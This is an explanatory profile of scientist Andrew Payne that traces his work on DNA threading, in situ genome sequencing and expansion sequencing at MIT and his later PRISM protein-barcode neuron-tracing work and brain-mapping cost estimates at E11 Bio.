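# Andrew Payne: from in situ sequencing at MIT to E11 Bio and brain mapping for AI safety

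## Andrew Payne's career and the methods it draws on

Andrew Payne is a scientist and engineer who invents methods for mapping cells and brains. He is the co-founder and chief executive of E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops cheaper ways to map the wiring of mammalian brains. Before that, he earned a PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he helped invent a way to read DNA under a microscope while it stays in place inside the cell.

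Hardly any of this work concerns artificial intelligence directly, but Payne has argued publicly that detailed maps of brains could help make AI safer. In May 2024 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on emerging technologies, brought 60 experts to Berkeley, California, to discuss whether neurotechnology could help align advanced AI with human values. One approach on the agenda was whole brain emulation, the simulation of a complete brain in software. The workshop's page, *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, lists a talk by Payne titled "Connectomics & AI Safety". The value of his argument depends partly on whether anyone can make such maps at a reasonable cost, which is the problem Payne now works on.

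### From Toronto to E11 Bio

Payne has a bachelor's degree in Engineering Science from the University of Toronto, according to his company biography, E11 Bio's *Andrew Payne*. The Foresight Institute's profile, also titled *Andrew Payne*, lists Engineering Physics instead. The two may not conflict, since Toronto's Engineering Science students specialise in their later years and can choose physics.

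He then spent time as a visiting student at the MIT Media Lab and at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a centre for biologically inspired engineering. *Andrew Payne*, his page at the Synthetic Neurobiology Group, where he did his PhD, mentions tools for a networked biology lab, tiny self-assembling structures made of peptides and nucleic acids, and a method for stretching and positioning strands of DNA. The DNA method led to a paper in July 2013, the first firm date in his research career.

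A long DNA molecule in water crumples into a tangle, so it must be straightened before anyone can read it by looking at it. Payne, Andregg and colleagues (2013), in *Molecular Threading*, described a machine that does this. A motor dips the tip of a fine glass needle, coated in plastic that DNA sticks to, into a droplet containing DNA. As the needle withdraws, it drags one or more strands into the air, and surface tension at the edge of the droplet pulls back on them, stretching them. The needle then touches a dry surface, leaves the strands there and shifts sideways by about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). It can repeat this cycle more than ten times a second.

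The resulting threads were very straight and nearly parallel. Across 120 of them, each about 20 micrometres long, the angle had a standard deviation of 1.16 degrees. The team had less control over the number of strands. In one sample, two of eleven expected threads were missing, and a single thread often held several strands, which is a drawback for the team's main intended use, reading the letters of DNA in an electron microscope.

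Credit for threading is less clear than the laboratory's page suggests. The page names the developers as "Andrew and his colleagues", but a company release, which the Foresight Institute's *Precise mechanical manipulation of individual long DNA molecules* quotes at length, names the brothers Michael and William Andregg as the inventors. They ran a start-up, Halcyon Molecular, and according to the release, researchers in George Church's laboratory at Harvard joined Halcyon staff in characterising the method further. Aeon Biowares, which issued the release, owned the intellectual property by then and so had a commercial reason to stress Halcyon's part. Still, both brothers are co-authors of the 2013 paper. Payne is documented only as its first author, so it would be unsafe to credit him with the original idea.

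Payne did his doctorate in the group of Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist and inventor at MIT. He received his degree from the Program in Media Arts and Sciences, the graduate programme of the Media Lab, where Boyden's group was based. The MIT Media Lab's *New paper describes DNA sequencing procedure* identifies Payne as a research assistant in the group before it moved to the McGovern Institute, MIT's institute for brain research. An older version of the Synthetic Neurobiology Group's page, from his student years, describes him as looking for new approaches to high-resolution light microscopy.

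Payne's thesis, *Scalable Methods for In Situ Genomics*, dated September 2021 and advised by Boyden, is about how DNA is folded and arranged inside the cell nucleus. The experiments used cultured human fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) and very early mouse embryos. The abstract does not mention brains or neurons, despite the group's name and Payne's later work on brain mapping. Payne, Chiang and colleagues had already published the thesis's central method, in situ genome sequencing (IGS), in *In situ genome sequencing resolves DNA sequence and structure in intact biological samples*, which appeared in *Science* online at the end of 2020 and in print in February 2021. Payne is one of the paper's three joint first authors.

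Payne moved into brain mapping soon after his thesis. The Foresight Institute's list of his recorded talks begins in 2022 with "A Neuroscientist's Toolbox", and every later title through 2025 is about brain mapping. By then he was working through E11 Bio. The company's page calls him its founder, but Convergent Research's page *Andrew Payne* has the same text under the heading "Co-founder & CEO", and the Foresight profile also calls him a "co-founder". He was the last-named author and one of two corresponding authors of a September 2025 preprint on PRISM, E11 Bio's platform for tracing neurons.

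### Recurring collaborators

Several people appear repeatedly in the author lists of these projects. Boyden advised the thesis, is one of the three senior authors of the IGS paper, and is the other corresponding author of the PRISM preprint.

Fei Chen was a graduate student of Boyden's and joint first author of the 2015 paper that introduced expansion microscopy. By the time of the IGS paper, he was on the Harvard faculty, and he shared senior authorship with Boyden and Jason Buenrostro, another Harvard biologist. Michalowski's *Sequencing inside cells*, an article for the general reader, names Chen, Boyden and Buenrostro as the leaders of the method's development, which is evidence against crediting IGS to Payne alone.

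George Church, a Harvard geneticist, has the longest record of collaboration with Payne. He co-authored the threading paper, helped supervise the IGS work and co-authored the PRISM preprint. He and Boyden also jointly advised Paul Reginato, another first author on the IGS paper. Reginato's thesis, *In situ genome sequencing*, covers the same method.

Adam Marblestone, a biophysicist by training, also co-authored the threading paper. He later shared senior authorship with Church and Boyden on the paper about expansion sequencing (ExSeq), a method for reading RNA in enlarged tissue. Payne is a middle author on that paper, and Chen is one of its joint first authors.

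The PRISM preprint lists Sam Rodriques and Payne as its last two authors and marks them as equal contributors. Rodriques also studied at MIT, with Boyden as co-supervisor. His thesis (Rodriques, 2019) ends with a proposal for well-funded science projects with clear goals and limited lifetimes, and E11 Bio is roughly that kind of organisation.

### What a connectome records and leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Connectomics is the work of making such maps. The map records the shape of each neuron, including the long, thin branches that reach other cells, and the position of each synapse. Researchers can use the map to work out which neurons can influence which others, and by what route.

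A connectome does not record which neurons were firing, or when, because researchers map dead, chemically preserved tissue. The wiring alone also does not show how strong a synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or which slower chemical signals were acting on the whole circuit. Researchers can recover part of this information, since larger synapses tend to be stronger and labels for particular proteins can reveal a synapse's type. But learning alters synapses throughout life, and even a perfect connectome describes one animal at one moment. These gaps matter for any argument that uses a wiring diagram to support a claim about what an animal wants or how it learns.

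An ordinary light microscope blurs together any two points closer than roughly 250 to 300 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a limit set by the wavelength of light and the optics of the lens. Synapses and the finest branches of neurons are smaller than this, as Behzadi, Ho and colleagues (2024) point out in *Expansion microscopy reveals neural circuit organization in genetic animal models*. If someone tracing a branch mistakes it for its neighbour, they will assign every synapse beyond that point to the wrong cell. Researchers have therefore usually relied on electron microscopes, which resolve far finer detail but are expensive and take specialised skill to run.

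### How expansion microscopy works

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of changing the microscope. Chen, Tillberg and Boyden introduced the technique in *Expansion Microscopy* (2015). Payne uses it but was not an author of that paper.

Behzadi and colleagues describe the procedure's four steps in detail. The first is anchoring, in which the researcher soaks preserved tissue in a chemical that attaches to proteins at one end and can bond to a gel at the other. The second is gelation. Small molecules, chiefly acrylamide and sodium acrylate, seep into the tissue in the cold, along with an agent that can link them together. At 37°C they join into a fine mesh that runs throughout the sample and bonds to the anchors.

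The third step is digestion, in which enzymes and detergents break down the tissue's structure so that it doesn't resist the stretching and distort the result. The anchored fragments and fluorescent labels keep their places on the mesh. Last, the researcher adds pure water. The sodium acrylate has left negative charges along the mesh, which draw water in, and the gel swells by the same factor in every direction. The swelling stops when the elastic pull of the mesh balances the pressure of the incoming water. *Beyond 4×* (Passmore, Serweta and Kapitein, 2026) reports that the gel in the original recipe swells to about four times its starting length.

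Two proteins that lie 100 nanometres apart appear as one spot under a light microscope that can only separate points at least 300 nanometres apart. After a fourfold expansion, they lie 400 nanometres apart and appear as two. The expansion lowers the microscope's effective limit, measured in the original tissue, from 300 nanometres to about 75. The McGovern Institute's *Ten years of bigger samples, better views* gives a similar figure of about 70 nanometres for the first published version of the method.

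Newer gels expand a sample about twentyfold in length in a single step. Other protocols expand the sample, build a second gel inside the first and expand again. A sample that grows fourfold in length grows 64-fold in volume, and one that grows twentyfold in length grows 8,000-fold in volume. The larger volume dilutes the fluorescent signal and makes imaging take longer. Gels that swell this much are also fragile, and small irregularities can make one region stretch more than another. For researchers tracing neurons across large pieces of brain, these drawbacks matter as much as image sharpness.

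Expansion is also useful for brain mapping because researchers can repeatedly wash new labels into an expanded sample and image it, which lets them locate dozens of different proteins in a single piece of tissue. Standard electron microscopy shows the outlines of cells very well but gives far less information about the molecules in them.

### What in situ sequencing is

The other technique behind Payne's career is in situ sequencing, which reads the letters of DNA or RNA under a microscope while the molecules stay in place. Conventional sequencing machines read molecules that a chemist has first extracted from cells, and the extraction destroys any record of where each one was. *Fourth-generation sequencing in the cell and the clinic*, a 2014 article, lists this spatial information as one of two differences between in situ sequencing and earlier generations of sequencing. The other is the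 ability to examine thousands of cells at once without taking the tissue apart.

A single molecule is too faint to read this way, so researchers first copy it in place. In a common version, which *Spatial Transcriptomics in Breast Cancer* (2026) describes, a short probe binds to an RNA molecule and closes into a ring. An enzyme then copies the ring many times into one long strand, which balls up where it formed. The researcher adds chemicals that make each ball glow in a colour that depends on one letter of its sequence, takes a picture, and repeats the process for another letter. After enough rounds, the series of colours at each spot gives a stretch of sequence, and the spot's position shows where the molecule was.

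Some versions read only a short tag that identifies a gene from a list chosen in advance, and these usually need only six to ten rounds. Versions that read whatever sequence is present can take more than 30. Payne and colleagues put the longest stretch that could be read at the time of their IGS paper at 30 letters, which is too short to place many fragments in a human genome of three billion letters, much of it repetitive.

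The other obstacle is crowding. The glowing balls take up room, so their signals overlap where molecules lie close together. Expansion helps here as well, because it moves the molecules apart before sequencing. *Expansion omics* (Dong, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes ExSeq as a combination of expansion and in situ sequencing. Payne contributed to ExSeq, which addressed crowding for RNA, and his thesis project addressed short reads for DNA.

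## Sequencing DNA and RNA inside intact cells at MIT

The DNA in a human cell is about two metres long and folds into a nucleus roughly ten micrometres across. How it folds affects which genes the cell can use. Before in situ genome sequencing (IGS), biologists studied this folding mainly with two kinds of methods. Hi-C sequences pairs of DNA fragments that lay close together in the nucleus. It covers the whole genome and identifies each fragment exactly, but it gives only a list of contacts, from which researchers must infer the shape. Fluorescence in situ hybridization (FISH) uses glowing probes that stick to particular sequences. It shows directly where those sequences are, but researchers must choose them in advance.

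Payne and colleagues point out that nobody could use both methods on the same cell, so it was hard to answer questions about the sequence and position of DNA in a single cell. In situ sequencing could in principle reveal both sequence and position, but its reads were too short. IGS avoids this limit by reading a short tag inside the cell and sequencing the DNA itself in an ordinary sequencing machine.

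### How IGS works

The researchers start with chemically preserved cells on glass or preserved embryos in a gel. They add Tn5 transposase, an enzyme that cuts DNA at roughly random places and attaches short synthetic pieces, called adaptors, to the cut ends. The preserved nucleus holds the fragments in place.

Next, the researchers cap both ends of each fragment with a hairpin, a strand of DNA that folds back on itself. The two hairpins close the fragment into a loop. One carries a random sequence that tags the fragment, and the other carries the starting point for copying. Overnight, an enzyme copies the loop into a ball of DNA 400 to 500 nanometres wide, large enough to see under a microscope.

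The team then reads the tags through repeated rounds of coloured labelling and imaging. The stretch read inside the cell is about 20 letters long, according to the Broad Institute's *New approach reveals genomes' sequence and structure directly within cells*. (The Broad is a genomics research centre run with MIT and Harvard, where several of the team worked.) The team can then stain the same sample with antibodies to show structures such as the lining of the nucleus.

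After imaging, they break up the sample, copy the DNA again in a test tube and run it through a commercial sequencer, which reads 150 letters from each end of a fragment, along with its tag. Breaking up the sample destroys the spatial arrangement, but the images have already recorded it.

Finally, software lines up the pictures from successive rounds, finds the centre of each spot in three dimensions and matches the colours there to the tags from the sequencer. Neighbouring spots blur together and the signal decays from round to round, so the software calculates the most probable match and tolerates some error. The microscope reading only has to be good enough to pick out one tag from those known to be in the sample.

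### How much of the genome IGS locates

Payne and colleagues tested IGS on 106 human fibroblasts and on 113 cells from 57 mouse embryos. The embryos comprised 24 zygotes (fertilised eggs that have not yet divided), 20 at the two-cell stage and 13 at the four-cell stage. The team located 286,335 fragments and estimated that 0.26% of the matches were false. The estimated rate was 1.70% in the fibroblasts and 0.05% in the embryos, which lowered the overall rate because they supplied 87% of the fragments.

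The method sampled the genome very sparsely, locating a median of 328 fragments per fibroblast nucleus. Each cell carries two copies of the three-billion-letter genome, so that is about one fragment for every 18 million letters. At 300 letters each, the fragments would add up to less than 100,000 letters, or about 0.003% of one copy of the genome.

Zygotes have much larger nuclei and yielded a median of 3,909 fragments. The median fell to 2,357 per nucleus at the two-cell stage and 1,074 at the four-cell stage. The balls of copied DNA take up space, so a small nucleus has room for fewer of them.

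Most genes are much shorter than the gaps between fragments, so IGS misses nearly all of them in any given cell. Payne and colleagues recommend FISH or single-cell Hi-C for fine details, such as the loops that bring a gene into contact with the DNA that regulates it. But whole chromosomes are tens or hundreds of millions of letters long, so a few hundred well-placed points can show how they are arranged.

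The fibroblasts served mainly to check the method, and the results agreed with earlier work. Fragments from each chromosome clustered, usually in two groups, one for each copy. Small chromosomes tended to lie near the centre of the nucleus. IGS also mapped about 250 classes of repetitive DNA at once, which earlier methods could not do. One common class, Alu, was scarce within about a micrometre of the nuclear edge, as previous studies had found.

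### What the mouse embryos showed

The embryo experiments produced the more novel biological findings. The team first worked out which parent each chromosome came from. Only about 3% of fragments, an average of 67 per cell, contained a DNA letter that differed between the two parental mouse strains. But a chromosome's fragments lie together, so a few of these are enough to show which parent the whole cluster came from. The team assigned 82% of all fragments to the mother or the father this way.

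In zygotes, the two parental genomes sit in separate compartments. IGS showed them mixing gradually as the embryo reached the two-cell and four-cell stages, which again matched earlier imaging studies. The chromosomes also changed orientation. From the two-cell stage onwards, their centromeres (where the cell's machinery attaches during division) gathered towards one side of the nucleus, a pattern almost absent in zygotes.

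The father's chromosomes in the zygote gave a less expected result. Averaged over many cells, they showed almost no large-scale structure, as Hi-C studies had reported. In individual cells, however, they had large blocks of DNA whose parts were close together in space, with a median size of 17.5 million letters. Their boundaries differed from cell to cell, so averaging erased them. Earlier single-cell Hi-C studies of zygotes had not detected these blocks. They are the paper's best evidence that measuring positions directly can reveal something that contact lists miss. The team does not know what forms the blocks or whether they have a function.

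The team also found signs that cells inherit the arrangement of their chromosomes. In two-cell embryos, the two sister cells had more similar arrangements than cells from different embryos. Nobody had watched the cells divide in the four-cell embryos, so the researchers assumed that the most similar pair in each embryo were sisters. This guarantees that presumed sisters will look alike but not that presumed cousins will, so the cousins are better evidence. Across 13 embryos, the cousins also resembled each other more than cells from different embryos did, which suggests that some of the arrangement survives two divisions.

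### Payne's part in IGS

According to the paper's contribution note, Payne and Paul Reginato developed the laboratory protocol and performed the experiments, and Zachary Chiang built the data-processing software. All three are equal first authors and also took part in the analysis and writing.

Church was one of the supervisors but not a senior author, and he is not listed as an inventor on the patent application for IGS. The application lists Payne, Reginato, Boyden, Buenrostro and Chen, which is further evidence that Payne helped invent the method. According to the Broad Institute, the senior scientists described the project as a "heroic effort" by the students Payne, Chiang and Reginato, who led the development of its technical steps and analyses.

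The thesis covers the same material in the same order. Payne ends it by discussing how IGS could scale, and anticipates many-fold improvements in the number of fragments and the resolution. The reasoning appears in the 2021 paper. If the size of the nucleus limits the number of fragments, swelling the nucleus should raise the limit, and expansion microscopy can increase its volume 50- to 100-fold.

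### Expansion sequencing of RNA

IGS built on work already under way in Boyden's and Chen's laboratories to sequence RNA inside cells. Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, so a map of RNA shows which genes are active and where. Neurons send some RNA far out along their branches, where it can supply proteins to distant synapses. Alon, Goodwin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Expansion Sequencing* that ExSeq can map this RNA. Their paper appeared in *Science* a few weeks before the print version of the IGS paper.

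Sequencing expanded tissue was chemically difficult mainly because the electric charges that make the gel swell also interfere with the enzymes. The team therefore set the expanded sample in a second, uncharged gel and neutralised the remaining charges. The tissue ended up about 3.3 times its original length.

The method has two versions. The untargeted version copies whatever RNA is present into DNA, reads a short stretch of each copy under the microscope, and then removes the copies and sequences them at greater length, much as IGS does. It needs no added tag to match the two readings, because copying starts at random points, which makes almost every short stretch distinctive. About 92% of the matches were unique, and the team discarded the rest.

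The targeted version detects only chosen genes. For each one, the researchers design a probe that binds to the gene's RNA and carries an identifying barcode. They then read this barcode instead of the RNA.

#### Results in mouse brain

Alon and colleagues first used the untargeted version on a slice of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In ten volumes, each about 100 micrometres wide, they detected 3,039 genes, about 16% of the genes that ordinary sequencing found in a neighbouring slice. They also traced 13 neurons and found RNA for transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) in the dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Some RNA in the dendrites still contained introns, sections that cells normally cut out before making a protein.

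These findings are based on very few molecules. The average traced neuron yielded 229 reads, and all but 30 were ribosomal RNA, the abundant RNA in the cell's protein-making machinery. The dataset contained 11 reads for transcription factors in the dendrites of labelled cells. The team estimated that the untargeted version detects 0.6% as many molecules of a given gene as the targeted version.

With the targeted version, the researchers mapped 42 genes in a strip of visual cortex about a millimetre across and sorted 1,154 cells into 15 types. The excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, were in the layers previous studies had described, while each type of inhibitory neuron was spread across several layers.

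They then looked for RNA from 34 genes in the hippocampus and obtained 1.2 million reads, of which 90,000 lay inside labelled neurons. Images of the expanded tissue were sharp enough to show dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses form. Across 106,000 spines they found only 730 RNA molecules from these genes, so more than 99% of the spines had none. The mix of RNA in spines differed from the mix in the rest of the neuron. RNA from *Shank1*, a gene for a protein that helps to organise synapses, was much more common in spines than in cell bodies, and appeared in spines both near the cell body and far from it.

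For brain mapping, being able to identify molecules inside such small structures matters more than any single gene. Alon and colleagues suggested that ExSeq could also read RNA barcodes added to label individual neurons and trace their connections. Payne's later work at E11 Bio has a similar aim but uses protein barcodes.

#### Results in a tumour

The team also applied targeted ExSeq to a biopsy from a patient whose breast cancer had spread to the liver. They measured 297 genes and assigned 771,904 reads to 2,395 cells, including tumour cells, several kinds of immune cell and fibroblasts.

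Because the researchers knew where each cell was, they could check whether cells behaved differently near particular neighbours. One group of tumour cells had more than five times as much RNA from *HIF1A*, a gene associated with low oxygen, when within 20 micrometres of a certain type of fibroblast. One group of B cells, a kind of immune cell, had four times as much RNA from *S100A8*, which regulates inflammation, when close to certain tumour cells.

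The sample came from one patient, and the team chose these genes because they showed the largest differences. The comparison also cannot establish whether the neighbours caused the change. Low oxygen in one part of the tumour, for example, might affect both the tumour cells and which fibroblasts live there. The experiment shows that ExSeq works on human clinical tissue and can suggest hypotheses about tumours for other studies to test.

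#### Who did what

Payne's part in ExSeq was much smaller than his part in IGS. He is listed thirteenth of 42 individual authors. According to the ExSeq paper's contribution note, he was one of six people who helped optimise the protocol. He also joined early discussions about sequencing the material again outside the tissue, a step that Shahar Alon and Chen conceived and carried out. IGS depends on the same step, so Payne's experience with ExSeq probably helped him there, though neither paper describes the idea passing from one project to the other. He is also one of the inventors on the ExSeq patents.

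Church had a more prominent role here than in IGS. He, Boyden and Marblestone were the three senior authors and initiated the project. Church and Boyden were the corresponding authors, and Boyden supervised the work. Both had commercial interests in the field. Church had co-founded ReadCoor, an in situ sequencing company that 10x Genomics later bought, and Boyden had co-founded Expansion Technologies, which works on expansion microscopy.

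### Later uses of the two methods

*Intact-cell sequencing lays bare new view of genome structure* (Williams, 2021) reported that the IGS team next planned to combine the method with expansion. A preprint of the combined method, *Expansion in situ genome sequencing links nuclear abnormalities to hotspots*, appeared in September 2024, and the final paper came out in *Science* in May 2025.

Payne is the fifth of 14 authors on that paper, *Expansion in situ genome sequencing links nuclear abnormalities to aberrant chromatin regulation* (Labade, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), which came from Buenrostro's and Chen's laboratories. Reginato, Church and Boyden are also authors. The Broad Institute's *New technique expands cells to sequence DNA and capture fine structural details* credits Ajay Labade, Chiang and Caroline Comenho with the years of work needed to combine the two techniques and does not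 mention Payne, so his contribution may lie mostly in the original method.

The new version expands nuclei about fivefold in length and roughly 125-fold in volume. That makes it practical to study ordinary cells with small nuclei, for which the original method was poorly suited. The gel's acrylamide concentration had to be tuned carefully because, in tests by Labade and colleagues, gels with less than about 2.7% acrylamide did not set properly, while denser ones had pores too small for the enzymes to get through.

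The team used the method on fibroblasts from a person with progeria, a rare disease that resembles accelerated ageing. In progeria, a faulty form of lamin, a protein that supports the nucleus, makes the nuclear lining fold inwards. The researchers found patches of abnormal gene regulation associated with these folds, where genes important to the cell's function were less active. The association was loose, since some patches did not coincide with any internal lamin. They also saw similar folds in cells from a 92-year-old without the disease. The images show lamin and gene activity at a single moment, so they cannot show whether the folds cause the changes. The team has also prepared DNA for sequencing in mouse intestine and rat heart cells, a first step towards using the method beyond cultured fibroblasts.

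Researchers have continued to use ExSeq without Payne. In *Super-Resolved Spatial Transcriptomics Reveals Early Changes in RNA Localization* (2025), Karasik, Eger and colleagues used the targeted version to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in mice. The last author is Alon, who now runs his own group at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The team compared three four-week-old female mice of a strain that develops Alzheimer's-like disease with three healthy females of the same age. At four weeks, the diseased strain has no amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease. The researchers mapped 101 genes in the hippocampus and collected 4.45 million reads.

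Dozens of genes differed in activity between the two groups. For others, the amount of RNA was the same but its distribution within the tissue had changed, which a measurement of total RNA in each region would miss. Karasik and colleagues report 23 such genes, but their list is organised by brain region and repeats some, so it contains 20 different genes. Several help neurons release chemical signals, and others belong to the immune system.

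The study had only three animals per group, and imaging many areas in the same mouse cannot make up for that. Three of the genes that differed in activity had changed in the same direction in an earlier study of mice of the same age, which gives those results some independent support. The changes in location have not yet been independently confirmed. The mice also carry mutations linked to inherited Alzheimer's, so the results may not apply to the far more common form that appears in old age.

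## Founding E11 Bio and developing PRISM

E11 Bio began in 2021, the year Payne finished his thesis, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* and Core Memory's *We Shall Finally Map The Brain* (2025), the page for a podcast interview with him. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* (2025) dates the launch to 2022. Both dates may be right, since Payne wrote in December 2024 that the team had come together over the previous two years.

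E11 Bio's *Meet the Team* lists three co-founders besides Payne: Jun Axup Penman, the chief operating officer; Johan Winnubst, the head of research and development; and Kathleen Leeper, the lead scientist for barcoding. By November 2026 the organisation, based in Alameda, California, had 20 staff.

### A nonprofit built for one task

E11 Bio is one of the first focused research organizations (FROs), which are nonprofits with a limited lifetime that each build one scientific tool or dataset as a public good. Like a start-up, an FRO employs a full-time team under a chief executive, but it has no investors to repay. The model suits tools that take too much engineering for a university laboratory and have no obvious buyer. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that Marblestone co-founded, sets up and supports FROs, including E11 Bio.

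Convergent Research lists four funders: Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel, and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation. E11 Bio has released its data and code openly, and academic and nonprofit laboratories can order its DNA constructs. E11 Bio has applied for a patent on the work, with Payne among the inventors.

Payne did much of the laboratory work on IGS himself, but his role in PRISM was different. According to the contribution note in the PRISM preprint, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), he helped conceive the project, develop the early methods, write the paper and supervise the study. Sung Yun Park imaged the tissue, Arlo Sheridan and William Patton wrote the tracing software, and Leeper's group made the barcodes.

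Balwit reports that Payne has a personal reason for working on the brain. He lost two grandparents to neurodegenerative diseases during his PhD and hopes brain maps will lead to new treatments. Convergent Research supported the reporting for Balwit's article, which does not quote Payne on why he left genomics. He may simply have seen brain mapping as another use for the same skills.

### The cost of proofreading

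In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) argued that human proofreading is the one remaining obstacle to mapping the mouse brain. Software can divide brain images into separate neurons, but it mistakenly breaks one neuron into pieces (a false split) or joins two together (a false merge), and people have to find and fix these errors. Payne estimates that this proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost.

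The largest mammalian brain map so far, according to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and contains over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Park and colleagues note that proofreading about 1,500 of its cells took more than a million corrections, or roughly 670 per cell. At that rate, the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would need about 47 billion corrections.

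*Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the British research charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take 100,000 person-years with present technology. Proofreading the fly brain took about 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

Payne's cost table, which he adapted from the Wellcome report, only just supports the 95% figure. It lists $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Proofreading therefore makes up 86% to 95% of the total. The share is higher without image processing, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* leaves out in its summary of the same report. Balwit gives 95% as the share for the fly brain, which may be the source of the figure.

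Proofreading is the largest cost in any of these figures, but eliminating it would not achieve Payne's target of a 100-fold saving. The other steps would still cost $1.1 billion, so the total would fall only seven- to twentyfold. He therefore also expects light microscopes to cut imaging costs tenfold and more efficient software to cut segmentation costs 10- to 100-fold. The remaining steps would then cost roughly $40 million to $110 million, which fits the $100 million goal that Balwit reports.

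This budget leaves almost no money for human work. Paying people to do just 1% of the proofreading in the Wellcome estimate would cost $70 million to $210 million. Payne accepts that software will always miss some errors. He also points out that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so computers would have to compress them as they arrive.

Payne later gave an even lower estimate in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, published in August 2025, where he and Marblestone suggest that a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million. They compare this with an earlier projection of a billion dollars and hundreds of person-years of proofreading. Both cost estimates are far below those in the Wellcome report.

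Costs have also been falling without PRISM. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts the cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At that price, reconstructing all the neurons of a mouse would still cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are much longer than those of a larval fish.

### How PRISM works

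PRISM makes neurons easier to tell apart before they are imaged. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, compare an ordinary brain image to a black-and-white subway map, where crossing lines are hard to tell apart without colour. Earlier researchers made neurons produce mixtures of fluorescent proteins, but a microscope can distinguish at most a few hundred such colours. RNA barcodes offer far more variety, but the RNA does not fill the cell, so it cannot show the cell's shape.

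The PRISM team uses proteins that fill the cell. Each is a copy of green fluorescent protein with a different short tag on the end, and the team calls each version a "bit". Each of the 18 bits is carried by its own version of a harmless virus. The researchers made the viruses as a single pool, which is cheaper than making them one at a time, and injected it into the hippocampus of year-old mice. Each neuron took up a random selection of the viruses and produced the corresponding proteins, which spread along its branches.

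At least three weeks later, the team preserved the brains, cut them into slices 50 micrometres thick and expanded the slices fivefold in a gel. Each pixel in the images covers 35 by 35 nanometres of the original tissue, and successive images are 80 nanometres apart. These figures describe pixel size and image spacing, although the announcement calls them the resolution. Fivefold expansion should let an ordinary light microscope separate points 50 to 60 nanometres apart.

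The bits look the same until antibodies bind to their tags. A microscope can separate only a few antibody colours at once, so the researchers stain several targets, image them, strip the antibodies off with hot detergent and repeat. IGS also relied on repeated rounds of imaging to read tags in place. According to the announcement, there were seven rounds of staining with up to six targets each, while according to the preprint there were eight stripping cycles and twelve rounds of imaging. The team restained one bit in every round so that software could align the images.

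The software then uses the barcodes twice, first in segmentation. One neural network cleans up the patchy barcode signal by estimating, for each point, the average barcode of the neuron there. Other networks score whether neighbouring pixels belong to the same cell, based on the cell's shape and its barcode. The software multiplies the shape and barcode scores, so it tends to join pixels only where both are high. This produces few false merges but leaves many neurons in pieces.

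The second use is automatic proofreading. The software calculates the average barcode of each piece, compares it with those of nearby pieces, and joins the pieces that match. It can join them even where the signal between them has disappeared. False splits are easier to repair this way than false merges, because a piece that contains two neurons has a mixture of their barcodes.

### How many neurons the barcodes can distinguish

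Each bit is either present or absent, so 18 bits allow 2<sup>18</sup> − 1, or 262,143, combinations with at least one bit. These combinations are not equally common. In the pilot study, each bit appeared in about 22% of labelled cells, and a typical cell had about four. There are 3,060 ways to choose four bits out of 18 but only 18 ways to choose one, so cells with a single bit often share a barcode, and they accounted for 70% of the clashes.

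The team's figure of 100,000 barcodes comes from a simulation. Park and colleagues used the barcode frequencies they had observed to estimate how many different barcodes would appear if an injection labelled a million cells. On average, ten cells would share each barcode. They estimated that with about 5,000 labelled cells, only half would have a unique barcode.

The 80% figure for unique barcodes comes from a much smaller group. The imaged volume contained 298 cell bodies, of which 146 had at least one bit. About 80% of those 146 had a barcode that no other cell in the group shared, which is only about 40% of all 298 cell bodies.

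Park and colleagues suggest that 30 bits could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. Thirty bits allow about a billion combinations, but the share of neurons with a unique barcode depends heavily on how often each bit appears. If each bit appeared independently in 22% of neurons, only about a fifth of the 70 million neurons would have a unique barcode, even if the viruses reached all of them. If each appeared in half of the neurons, about 94% would. E11 Bio therefore needs to improve viral delivery as well as design more tags. Repeated barcodes are less of a problem when the cells that share them are far apart, because the software compares only nearby pieces.

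### Results and limits of the pilot

The pilot covered about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, the volume of a cube about 0.2 millimetres on each side. The team imaged the 18 bits and five synaptic proteins in it, for a total of 23 targets.

The main result is that software could trace labelled neurons about eight times as far before making an error as it could from a single-colour image. Payne and colleagues explain this as the product of two gains. Using barcodes in segmentation lengthened the error-free trace about fourfold, from 4.6% to 18% of the longest possible, and automatic proofreading supplied the rest. The gain from proofreading looks smaller in the preprint's main text. In the region where the team tested it, proofreading raised the figure from 45% to 61%, or by a little over a third. Combined with the fourfold gain from barcodes, that gives a total improvement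 of between five and six times.

In the same test, automatic proofreading cut the score for false splits by 60% but nearly tripled the much smaller score for false merges.

The number of corrections affects the budget more than the length of the trace does. Using barcodes in segmentation reduced the corrections needed before automatic proofreading from 1,466 to 690, a drop of about 53%, which is far short of removing 99% of the work. The eightfold gain also cannot be applied directly to the Wellcome estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion, because the gain was measured against single-colour light microscopy and the estimate assumes electron microscopy.

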